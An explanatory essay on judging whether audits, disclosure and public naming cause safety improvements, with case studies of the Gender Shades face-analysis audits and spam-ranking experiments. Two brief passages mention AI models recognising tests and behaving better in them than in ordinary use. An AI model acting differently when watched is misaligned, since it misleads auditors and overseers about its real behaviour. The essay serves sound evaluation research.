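# Do Audits, Disclosure and Public Naming Make Deployed AI Systems Safer? How to Tell Cause from Coincidence

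## The question and the causal ideas needed to answer it

Much of the oversight of artificial intelligence comes from outside the companies that build it. Researchers and specialist firms audit AI systems, nonprofit groups publicly score companies, legislatures require disclosure, and courts and regulators issue orders. Each of these is an *oversight intervention*, an outside action meant to change how a company builds or runs a system. Some systems improve afterwards, and people then claim that a particular intervention caused a particular change. This kind of claim, called *attribution*, is hard to prove because AI companies keep replacing their products for their own reasons.

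Suppose researchers audit a chatbot and find that it gives dangerous medical advice in a fifth of their test conversations, and newspapers report the result. Four months later the company releases a new version. The researchers repeat the test, find that the rate has more than halved, and announce that their audit made the product safer. They may be right, but the company may have begun training the new version before the audit, and a rival chatbot that nobody tested may have improved just as much over the same four months. The audit made the product safer only if the new version is safer than the one the company would have released without the audit.

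Published work makes such claims fairly freely. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software often favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter published the code and ran a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats the outcome as a success for outside scrutiny. The paper draws the same lesson from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face-analysis products. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) holds that a public backlash pressured Apple into apologising and letting users choose whether to have their recordings reviewed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point to government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety problems that developers then addressed before releasing their models. The government testing is the strongest of these cases, because the developers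 worked on the same problems that the testers had found. Even so, the companies' own staff might have caught those problems before launch.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of promises that AI companies made to the US government in 2023, raises the right question: did the companies do anything they would not have done anyway? It recommends that companies report what they did about each promise so that outsiders can tell.

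### From an outside action to less harm

Several steps lie between an intervention and any benefit to the public. Outsiders act, someone inside the company decides to respond, engineers change the system that people use, and people then suffer less harm. The process can stop at any step, so evidence that a company decided to respond does not show that its product changed.

A published policy is usually the easiest decision to observe. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will test their models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, went through one of these clause by clause and graded how strongly each clause binds the people it addresses. They concluded that OpenAI's framework of April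 2025 requests some risk evaluations and demands none, and that it leaves the chief executive free to reject the recommendations of the company's own safety advisers. (OpenAI may well do more than the text requires. That is a matter of practice, and the text cannot settle it.)

Companies also revise their frameworks after adopting them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions failed to identify 64% of the material changes on a strict standard, and 30% on a lenient standard that gives credit for naming the commitment without saying how it changed. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, anyone who counts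 a company's adoption of a framework as a success of public pressure should also check how the framework has changed since.

Even if the company does what its policy promises, the system people use may differ from the one auditors examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. A system may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, models are increasingly likely to recognise certain tasks as tests and to behave differently in them.

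A real change in the system can also leave the amount of harm unchanged. If one chatbot stops explaining how to make a poison but another still does, a determined poisoner can switch to the second. The *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), an earlier instalment of the same assessment, acknowledges that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Sociologists who study organisations call these gaps *decoupling*. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell distinguish the gap between policy and practice, where an organisation does not do what it says, from the gap between means and ends, where it does what it says but gets no closer to its goal. They think the second is more common and more consequential. An AI company could have this second gap if it ran every evaluation it promised, but the evaluations measured something with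 little bearing on what happens to users.

Researchers can skip the middle of the chain and measure harm directly, as they do when they count road deaths to study policing. This gives an estimate of the whole effect but doesn't show how it came about. For AI products, test scores are usually easier to get than counts of harm, which is why so many claims of success are based on how the system performs rather than on how much harm occurs.

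### The counterfactual

A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same company or system without the intervention. Statisticians write it in the notation of potential outcomes. Let Y be the outcome, say the share of test conversations in which a system fails. Each system has two potential outcomes: Y(1), its failure rate if someone audits it, and Y(0), its failure rate if nobody does. The effect of the audit on that system is

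Y(1) − Y(0).

After the audit, researchers can measure Y(1) but not Y(0), even if they keep collecting data about the same system. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) call this by its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*

Researchers therefore usually aim at an average over a group. Write D = 1 for the *treated group*, the systems that received the intervention, and D = 0 for the *comparison group*, the systems that researchers use to estimate what would have happened without it. With E for "the average of" and the upright bar for "among", the target is

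E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1],

the average effect on the systems that somebody actually audited. It need not hold for the rest of the industry.

Comparing the two groups only after the event can give a badly wrong answer. Sant'Anna (2026), in *ECON 730*, a set of university lectures, gives a made-up example of job training that attracts low-paid workers. Afterwards the trained workers earn 25.5 on average and the untrained 31, so training appears to have lowered pay by 5.5, when it actually raised the trained workers' pay by 4.5. Without training they would have earned 21, which is 10 less than the others, and the comparison adds that gap to the true effect, giving 4.5 − 10 = −5.5. Similarly, if audits are concentrated on chatbots that already behave badly, this comparison can make auditing look like a cause of bad behaviour.

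The psychologist Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that ambiguous results and a lack of comparable cases help administrators by giving them more control over what people say about their programmes. Campaigners and auditors who need to show results to their funders are in much the same position.

### Three ways to estimate it

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who receives the intervention. A regulator with the staff to audit 100 of 200 similar products could draw the 100 by lot. The lot has no connection with how careful a company is or how fast it was already improving, so the two groups would have had the same outcomes on average had nobody audited anyone:

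E[Y(0) | D = 1] = E[Y(0) | D = 0].

The failure rate among the unaudited products then estimates the missing counterfactual, and the difference between the two groups' failure rates estimates the effect of auditing. However, the groups are alike only on average. Large accidental differences between them are unlikely with 200 products but quite likely with ten, which is a serious problem in an industry with few large companies.

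Usually nobody drew lots. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call *difference-in-differences* arguably the most popular design for studies that have to do without randomisation. It needs a *baseline*, a measurement of the outcome taken before the intervention, for both groups. The estimate is the change in the treated group minus the change in the comparison group over the same period:

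(treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

In an invented example, auditors examine one AI system and publish their findings. Nobody audits a similar system from another company. An independent laboratory gives both systems the same test before and after the audit.

| Invented figures | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited system | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
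| Unaudited system | 18% | 11% | −7 points |

The audited system's failure rate fell by 12 percentage points, but the unaudited system's also fell, by 7 points. If the audited system would have improved by the same amount without the audit, its failure rate would have fallen to 13%. It fell to 8%, so the estimated effect of the audit is a reduction of 5 points, less than half of what the auditors would claim if they looked only at the first row.

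Everything hangs on that "if". Its name is the *parallel-trends assumption*, and Roth and colleagues write it, with subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after, as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | D = 0].

This means that, without the intervention, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average, even if they started at different levels. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) puts this another way: the gap between the groups would have stayed the same size. In the invented example, the audited system started 2 points worse and, without the audit, would have ended 2 points worse.

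No data can confirm the assumption, because part of it concerns what would have happened without the audit. Researchers often check whether the groups followed similar trends before the audit. Roth and colleagues consider this check less reassuring than it seems, because the tests often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence, and keeping only the analyses that pass itself distorts the results.

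*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses that the choice of scale also matters. The unaudited system's fall from 18% to 11% is a drop of 7 percentage points, or 39%. If the audited system would also have improved by 39% without the audit, it would have reached about 12.2%, and the estimated effect shrinks from 5 points to about 4.2. We can't tell from the four numbers alone which scale is right.

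The estimated effect of a policy can also depend on whom it is averaged over. Sant'Anna's lectures illustrate this with the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states adopted in 2014 and others did not. The estimated effect on deaths among working-age adults was an increase of 0.1 per 100,000 when every county counted equally, but a decrease of 2.6 when counties were weighted by population. Neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The same choice arises with AI companies, where one product may have a thousand times as many users as another, so an average per company can be very different from an average per user.

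*Regression discontinuity* can be used when a rule determines who receives the intervention. Campbell and Stanley included it in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* in the 1960s. Imagine a law that requires an audit of every AI product with at least a million users. Products with ten million users differ in many ways from products with ten thousand, but a product with 1,010,000 users is probably much like one with 990,000. If failure rates average 12% just below the line and 9% just above it, the 3-point drop is an estimate of the audit requirement's effect.

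That estimate applies to products of about that size and perhaps to no others. It also requires a good number of products near the line, no other rule that starts at the same point, and companies that cannot choose which side they fall on. If firms with slightly over a million users can escape the audit by deleting some dormant accounts, those that remain just above the line will be the ones that did not mind being audited.

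### What can go wrong

The most common mistake in crediting oversight with an improvement is to ignore the *background trend*, the improvement or decline that would have occurred anyway. A translation app that critics attacked in March may make fewer errors in June because its maker switched to a newer model, as every rival did. A comparison group solves this problem if both groups share the same trend. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examines a campaign that the state began in 1955. *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (Glass, 1968) uses data supplied by Campbell and Ross on road deaths in Connecticut and four neighbouring states. The neighbours can serve as a comparison group because safer cars or a mild winter would have lowered deaths in all five states.

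*Selection of targets* is harder to deal with. Companies are not audited at random, whether auditors pick them or they volunteer. A firm that invites auditors in may have just hired a large safety team, and so would have improved faster than its rivals even without the audit. Difference-in-differences can account for a treated group that starts out better or worse, but not for one that would have changed at a different rate anyway.

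A related trap is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to score closer to average next time (also called reversion to the mean, as in de Mesquita and Fowler's 2021 textbook *Thinking Clearly with Data*). Imagine forty chatbots that each fail 15% of the time in the long run. A campaign group puts 200 questions to each and publicly names the worst. By luck alone, the worst will typically fail around 20% of the questions. When the group tests it again, its failure rate will probably be near 15%, and the group will report that naming it worked. If the group compares it with a chatbot whose first result was ordinary, that chatbot's failure rate will probably change little, so difference-in-differences will still count the whole 5-point drop as an effect of naming.

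Companies can also act before an intervention because they expect it. Brundage and colleagues hope for this, since a developer that expects independent review may invest in stronger protections earlier. But a study that measures its baseline after those early improvements will miss them. Suppose the audited company in the invented example had heard about the audit in advance and cut its failure rate from 20% to 14% before anyone measured it. The study would then record a fall of 6 points, against 7 at the unaudited company, and an audit that worked would look slightly harmful. Researchers call the assumption that companies did not act early *no anticipation*, and Sant'Anna gives policies announced in advance as the typical case in which it fails.

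*Spillover* is an effect of the intervention on companies that did not receive it. Engineers at the unaudited company can read the published audit and fix the same fault in their own system. If 3 of that company's 7 points of improvement came from such fixes, the background trend was only 4 points, and the audit's true effect on the audited company was 8 points, not the 5 the formula gives. Spillover can also make an effect look too large. When one image generator blocks abusive requests, the people making them may move to a rival. The rival's record then worsens, which makes the first company's change look better than it was.

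Sometimes *several pressures act at once*. For example, a newspaper might expose a companion app in the same month that a parent sues its maker and a regulator opens an inquiry, and the next month the app might begin checking users' ages. A difference-in-differences comparison with a rival that faced none of these pressures estimates their combined effect. Separating their individual effects requires other evidence, such as companies that faced only the lawsuit, or dated internal documents showing what staff thought they were responding to.

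The remaining threats concern measurement. One is a *changed yardstick*, where the way of counting differs between the two dates. If a company stopped recording half-finished dangerous answers as failures, its failure rate would drop even though the system hadn't changed. People have long had this worry about official figures. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a study of police statistics under political pressure, Seidman and Couzens quote Campbell's warning that once the public uses a set of records to judge performance, "politically motivated changes in record keeping" will follow.

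*Gaming* means raising the measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. The measure stays the same and the company fits the system to it, for example by training a chatbot on the questions the auditors published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against this, and one way to do so is to keep some questions secret. Secret questions can detect training on the public ones, but not a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

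## Public naming of biased face-analysis products, 2018

The best-known claim that an outside audit improved commercial AI products concerns software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. In 2017 several companies sold this feature as part of face-analysis services that other firms could build into their apps. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had noticed that some commercial programs could not find a face in her photographs, and that the ones that did got her gender wrong. She and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru set out to measure how common such errors were and whom they affected.

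In two face collections that researchers already used to test face analysis, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could fail badly on darker-skinned people and still score well. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differed widely in skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, or about 270 people.

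In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through Microsoft's and IBM's services and through Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. The table gives each service's error rate for each group.

| Error rate, spring 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
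| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Poor photographs from some of the African parliaments might have explained part of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were sharp and consistent and showed people with both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits and no one from the other groups.

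### Private notice, public naming and the second test

On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent their paper to the three companies with the company names removed. The public learned the names on 9 February 2018, when *The New York Times* reported the study, and Buolamwini presented it at a conference two weeks later. The follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), calls this sequence *coordinated bias disclosure* and models it on the way security researchers handle software flaws. The researcher documents the flaw, warns the maker privately and allows time for a repair, then publishes the flaw and the maker's response whether or not the maker has fixed it. The study also argues for naming several competitors at once, because when one repairs its product, the others come under pressure to do the same.

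On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three services with the same portraits. All three companies had released new versions by then. They also tested two companies that the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition company. In the table below, the gap is the difference in percentage points between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

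| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos (not named) | nobody measured it | 22.5% | nobody measured it | 22.5 |
| Amazon (not named) | nobody measured it | 31.4% | nobody measured it | 31.4 |

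Chance in the choice of test faces cannot explain the improvement at the three named companies, since both tests used the same faces. Regression to the mean isn't a serious worry either, because Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the companies for bad scores on this test. They chose Microsoft and IBM for their market share and investment in AI, and Face++ to see whether a product developed in Asia would behave differently. Microsoft's service got about 56 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women wrong in 2017 and about 4 in 2018, so the software had changed and become much better on these photographs.

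### The missing baseline

It is harder to say whether the audit caused the change, because the 2017 error rates for the comparison group, Amazon and Kairos, are missing. A difference-in-differences estimate needs error rates for both groups before and after the audit. The 2018 rates alone cannot show whether Amazon and Kairos had not improved since the first audit or had improved as fast as the others from much higher error rates.

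Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this. They write that the earlier performance of the two companies is unknown and that nobody can draw conclusions about how fast their products improved. In the same passage they nevertheless conclude that the audit did much more to reduce disparities in the products it targeted than in the others. The second statement needs exactly the information that the first says is missing. What they observed is that the targeted products had smaller disparities in August 2018. (Buolamwini also co-wrote both studies, so one of the auditors was assessing the success of her own audit. The error counts leave little room for bias, but the interpretation leaves more.)

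The error rates of the two unnamed companies offer indirect evidence that public naming led to improvement. In August 2018, Amazon misclassified 8.7% of all the faces and Kairos 6.6%. These rates were close to those of the named companies in 2017 and well above those of Microsoft and Face++ by 2018. If all five products had been about equally good in 2017, Amazon and Kairos had barely improved in fifteen months. But neither has a 2017 baseline, so we can't tell whether they started at the same level.

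The data still make it unlikely that all such software was simply improving by similar amounts. Among darker-skinned women, the error rate fell by 17.7 percentage points at IBM, 19.3 at Microsoft and 30.4 at Face++. If Amazon's error rate had fallen by as much to reach 31.4%, it would have started between 49% and 62%, which is about as high as random guessing would produce (50%) or higher. This calculation uses figures from Raji and Buolamwini's paper but does not appear in it.

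The same reasoning works for any assumed baseline. Let b be the percentage of darker-skinned women that the unnamed company's product misclassified in 2017. The error rate at the three named companies fell by 22.5 points on average, so with Amazon as the comparison the estimated effect of the audit is

−22.5 − (31.4 − b) = b − 53.9,

and with Kairos it is b − 45.0. A negative number means that the audit reduced errors.

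| Assumed error rate in 2017 | Estimated effect, compared with Amazon | Estimated effect, compared with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2018 | −22.5 points | −22.5 points |
| 34.7%, the worst that anyone measured in 2017 | −19.2 | −10.3 |
| 45% | −8.9 | 0.0 |
| 50%, a coin toss | −3.9 | +5.0 |

The estimated effect would disappear only if Amazon's product had misclassified more than half of darker-skinned women in 2017. This is unlikely but possible, since a program that tends to label these women as men can do worse than chance. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, two of the three audited products had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for the women with the very darkest skin. With Kairos as the comparison, a starting error rate of 45% is enough to remove the effect. That is still about ten points higher than the error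 rate of any of the three audited products for darker-skinned women overall.

A common trend looks even less plausible when improvement is measured relative to the starting error rate. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 93%, Face++ by 88% and IBM by 51%. Amazon cannot have matched Microsoft or Face++, because even if its product had misclassified every one of these women in 2017, falling to 31.4% would have been only a 69% cut. The same is true of Kairos. Either company could have matched IBM, but Kairos would have had to start at 46% and Amazon at 64%.

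General progress in the industry is therefore a poor explanation for the whole improvement, though it may well explain part of it. The table shows how quickly the estimate shrinks as the assumed baseline rises. These calculations also don't rule out the possibility that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ would have improved faster than Amazon and Kairos without the audit. Five companies is also a very small sample. If the audit had made no difference and the auditors had chosen which three companies to name at random, those three would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten (a simple permutation test).

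Amazon and Kairos also can't show what happens to a face-analysis product that outsiders leave alone, because Raji and Buolamwini selected both after the first audit, for reasons connected with the controversy around it. They picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with *Gender Shades*. Its chief executive had written about the findings and about his own stake in the problem as a minority founder. If Kairos had also started repairing its software, the audit's effect had spilled over to it, and comparing the named companies with Kairos understates that effect. They picked Amazon after news that it was promoting its face recognition to police forces. Amazon was under a different kind of pressure, since the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, also tested its product and criticised it publicly in 2018.

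### When the companies began their repairs

Without a baseline for the comparison group, the next best evidence is the order of events inside each company. Raji and Buolamwini report that IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. These counts seem to start from the private notice on 19 December 2017, which was 189 days before Microsoft's announcement, dated 26 June 2018. Counted from the newspaper report that first named the companies, the delays were 14, 137 and 138 days.

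IBM's new face classifier took longer than fourteen days to build. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that his team had been working on it for "roughly eight to nine months". That puts the start in May or June 2017, about half a year before the private notice. Puri said the model was not specifically a response to Buolamwini's paper, though IBM had addressed her questions directly and tested the model against her benchmark.

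The dates make it hard to believe that either the notice or the naming started IBM's project, although Puri's account comes only from an interview, and a company has some reason to say it was already fixing a problem when outsiders found it. The notice or the naming may still have affected what IBM checked before the release, or brought the release forward. An unknown and possibly large part of the 17.7-point fall in IBM's error rate would therefore have happened anyway.

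The evidence for an effect is better at Microsoft. Microsoft said in its June announcement that the update addressed "recent concerns" about differences between skin tones, and it linked to the *Gender Shades* project. Its engineers had expanded and revised the data they used to train and test the software, started collecting new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. These changes addressed the fault that the auditors had reported. A press report the next day, *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* (Corbett and Vanian, 2018), connected the update to the 20.8% error rate from the audit.

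Even so, Microsoft had some interest in the subject before the notice. On 4 December 2017, fifteen days earlier, it had published an article about its researchers' attempts to train AI systems on data that better reflect the real world. Gebru had done the audit work as a graduate student at Stanford but had moved to Microsoft Research by the time the audit appeared, so her new colleagues may have heard about the results before the official notice. If so, the audit would still be a cause of the update, but the 189 days would understate how long Microsoft took to respond.

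Megvii explained its update less than the other companies did, but Raji and Buolamwini searched only English-language company posts and American news coverage, so they could easily have missed statements in Chinese. Megvii released its update one day after Microsoft did. That is too little time to retrain and launch a product, so Megvii was not reacting to Microsoft's launch, although both companies may have been responding to the same publicity.

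The dates are also not enough to separate the effect of the private notice from that of the public naming, because all three companies received both, 52 days apart. If the auditors had warned a fourth company and never named it, its later record would have shown what a private warning can do without publicity. For IBM, the naming came too late to have produced the new model. For Microsoft and Face++, the release came more than four months after the naming, so either the notice or the naming could have mattered.

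### How much better the products became

The audit could also have led companies to do well on the test portraits without improving much on other people's faces. Raji and Buolamwini kept the portraits private between the two tests, so no company could train on their copy. However, the published paper described the set well enough for anyone to rebuild it from parliamentary websites, and IBM did so.

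IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own test, while the auditors, Raji and Buolamwini, measured 16.97%. IBM's software attaches a confidence score to each answer, and IBM counted only the answers with a score above 99%. The auditors counted every answer, because a customer's app has to handle uncertain faces too. In 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru had found that the scores were almost always near the maximum for lighter-skinned people but ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. If the new model behaved similarly, IBM's rule excluded many of the faces the software was most likely to get wrong. In June 2018, IBM reported a nearly tenfold fall in its error rate, which matches a fall from 34.7% to 3.46%, but the rate had roughly halved by the auditors' count.

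Microsoft's figures fit the independent test better. The company claimed to have cut errors for darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20, and the error rate for darker-skinned women on the auditors' portraits fell by a factor of about 14.

The auditors' measure also has a weakness, because it leaves out any photograph in which the software finds no face. Buolamwini's first experience with these products was of this failure, which the measure would not have counted as an error.

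*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a later test, run in October 2019 on different faces: photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. It covered Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier audit had covered. For guessing gender, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. Microsoft's improvement therefore extended beyond portraits of parliamentarians.

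Amazon had scored poorly in the second test, when it was in the comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini published that score in 2019, and Amazon then released a new version. Its good result soon after being named is what one would expect if naming works. The two gaps, 31.4 points and 0.5, come from different sets of photographs, so subtracting one from the other would not give a valid measure of improvement. As in the second test, the unaudited comparison, now Clarifai, had no earlier measurement.

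Raji and colleagues also tested the same products on guessing a person's age, a task the earlier audits had not examined. The gaps were 29.5 points at Microsoft and 29.1 at Amazon, which suggests that audits may push companies to fix only the tasks they expect to be tested on publicly. Comparing two tasks within one company helps make up for the small number of companies, since both tasks share the same management, budget and publicity. But age is much harder to guess than gender. Microsoft's overall accuracy was 74% for age and 99.9% for gender, and a product that makes hardly any mistakes has no room for a large gap. Nobody had measured the age gaps before the audits, so they might have been even wider in 2017. Clarifai's age gap was smaller, at 11.2 points, though its overall accuracy on age was only 55%.

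Some of the missing measurements can no longer be made. The companies have replaced the versions they sold in 2017, and only Amazon could still test its old product, if it kept a copy. Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019 and that Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall after the second audit. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), has also stopped distributing the original portraits because European privacy law now protects many of them. AJL's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* offers the recorded outputs of the 2017 products instead.

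### Face recognition and sales to police

Recognising a particular person is a different task from guessing gender, and errors in recognition can lead the police to the wrong suspect. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, which covered most of the industry. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, the algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African-American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African-American women often had the highest rate of false matches. The tests show that large racial differences persisted in recognition after the named companies had narrowed the gaps in guessing gender, but they give no estimate of the audit's effect because they did not compare the industry before and after *Gender Shades*.

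Some accounts credit the audit with a much larger result. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it. MIT News's collection of press coverage of Buolamwini's work includes one report that *Gender Shades* inspired IBM's decision and another that her research helped persuade the companies to take these steps.

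The audit probably contributed to the announcements, since critics of the technology had been using it for two years. Amazon shareholders cited it in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. But the announcements came 28 months after the first public naming, during nationwide protests over racial injustice and policing. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville had already restricted or banned the technology, and members of Congress had proposed several bills. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, had since been audited too, and it made its announcement in the same month as Microsoft and IBM. Comparing audited and unaudited companies, as was possible in August 2018, therefore no longer helps to isolate the audit's effect.

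## Randomised warnings and public rankings in internet security

The face-analysis auditors warned all three companies privately before naming them, so their results cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the naming. A 2014 experiment on spam email separated the two by randomly choosing which organisations were warned privately and which were named publicly.

Most spam comes from computers that criminals have taken over without the owners' knowledge. An organisation that sends out a lot of it therefore probably has weak security. But the spam mostly bothers outsiders, so the organisation has little reason to pay for a repair. Andrew Whinston of the University of Texas at Austin thought that an unflattering comparison with competitors might supply one. Shu He, Gene Moo Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume*,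 a paper Whinston co-wrote, tested the idea on 7,919 US organisations. They sorted these into groups of three, matched by industry and size, and treated each member of a group differently:

- The first heard nothing.
- The second received a private email with its spam volume, some of the internet addresses the spam came from, and its rank among similar organisations.
- The third received a similar email, which added that anyone could look up its figures on a public website.

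The researchers counted spam using a blocklist, a service that records spam arriving at decoy mailboxes and large mail servers, so they needed no help from the organisations. Brooks reports in *Spam Shaming to Improve Cybersecurity* that, over the next six months, organisations that received the private email did not reduce their spam compared with those that heard nothing. Public listing made little difference to the smaller spammers over that period either, but the quarter that had sent the most spam cut it by a third. Technology firms and service organisations (including banks, hospitals and universities) responded most.

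Regression to the mean cannot explain that cut, because it would have reduced spam by about as much among the heaviest spammers in the group that was not contacted.

The evidence that publicity itself helps is less firm. Brooks compares each kind of email with no contact, but measuring the extra effect of publicity requires comparing the public and private groups with each other. One estimate can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two differ little. The effect also appeared only in a subgroup, and subgroups produce more false positives than whole samples do. However, He and colleagues found that organisations influenced others in their industry after the experiment. If this spillover reached the uncontacted organisations, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

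### The rankings before the experiment

Whinston's group had been publishing monthly rankings on SpamRankings.net since May 2011, listing the ten worst organisations for spam in each of several countries. The university's own account, UT News' *Researchers Take Down Spam One Day at a Time* (2013), reports that spam from Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles, fell from 55,132 messages to 6,414 and later to almost nothing. John Quarterman, who worked on the rankings, ruled out the possibility that the listed medical organisations had merely persuaded the blocklist to ignore their addresses.

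That story has no comparison group, and a letter from a medical centre's security chief shows why it needs one. *Improving Internet Security Through Information Disclosure* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2013) quotes him as saying that when his centre first topped the list, his staff traced thousands of messages to one user, who changed her password, and the spam stopped. He credited the listing with giving the centre "additional impetus" to stay clean, and it may well have done so. But an organisation whose spam comes from one hijacked account will top the ranking in the month of the hijacking and look much better soon afterwards, whether or not anyone publishes the ranking.

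Tang and colleagues used a comparison group that was not randomly chosen. They published rankings for four countries where they expected to get attention, and paired each with a country of similar population and spam volume whose rankings they did not publish. The table shows how far monthly spam fell in each country.

| Rankings published | Fall in spam | Rankings kept private | Fall in spam |
|---|---|---|---|
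| United States | 69% | Indonesia | 50% |
| Canada | 49% | Malaysia | 42% |
| Belgium | 56% | Netherlands | 71% |
| Turkey | 45% | Iran | 20% |

Spam fell by an average of 55% with published rankings and 46% without, so most of the improvement was background trend. Spam can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to rankings. In 2011 Microsoft and others shut down a single network of hijacked computers, and global spam quickly dropped by a third. The ranked country did better in three of the four pairs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good 31% of the time. The exception was Belgium and the Netherlands, which an early plan for these experiments, RIPE Labs' *Internet Reputation Experiments for Better Security*, had used as its example of two countries similar enough to compare.

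After adjusting for earlier spam and the size of each network, Tang and colleagues estimated that the rankings reduced spam by about 16%. This estimate depends heavily on the adjustment, which shrank the effect from 103,197 to 17,757 messages per network per month. If the adjustment missed some other difference between the two sets of countries, the remaining effect could easily be wrong. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that suitable pairs of countries are hard to find and said that randomised trials were under way.

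### Repeating the experiment

Several of the same researchers ran another trial in 2017, on 1,262 organisations in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, by Zhuang, Choi and colleagues, reports that half of the organisations received three emails, two months apart, with a link to a public website that displayed their security record. The other half received nothing. Spam fell by roughly 13% on one blocklist, if the logarithmic estimate is read as a percentage, but did not measurably change on another. The number of phishing sites (fake web pages that steal passwords) on the organisations' servers did not measurably change either. The researchers suggest that web-hosting firms were reluctant to remove phishing sites because the sites' owners were paying customers.

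When Zhuang and colleagues looked only at organisations that had been sending spam beforehand, the estimated reduction on the first blocklist rose to about 35%, close to what He and colleagues had found among heavy spammers. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Zhuang and colleagues selected only the treated organisations for having sent spam, and included each one's matched partner from the comparison group however much spam the partner had sent. Unless the matching had already paired organisations with similar spam volumes, regression to the mean could account for part of the estimated reduction.

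They also found clear reductions after the first two emails but not after the third, and concluded that organisations had stopped paying attention. That may be right, but the estimate for the third email is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first email's.

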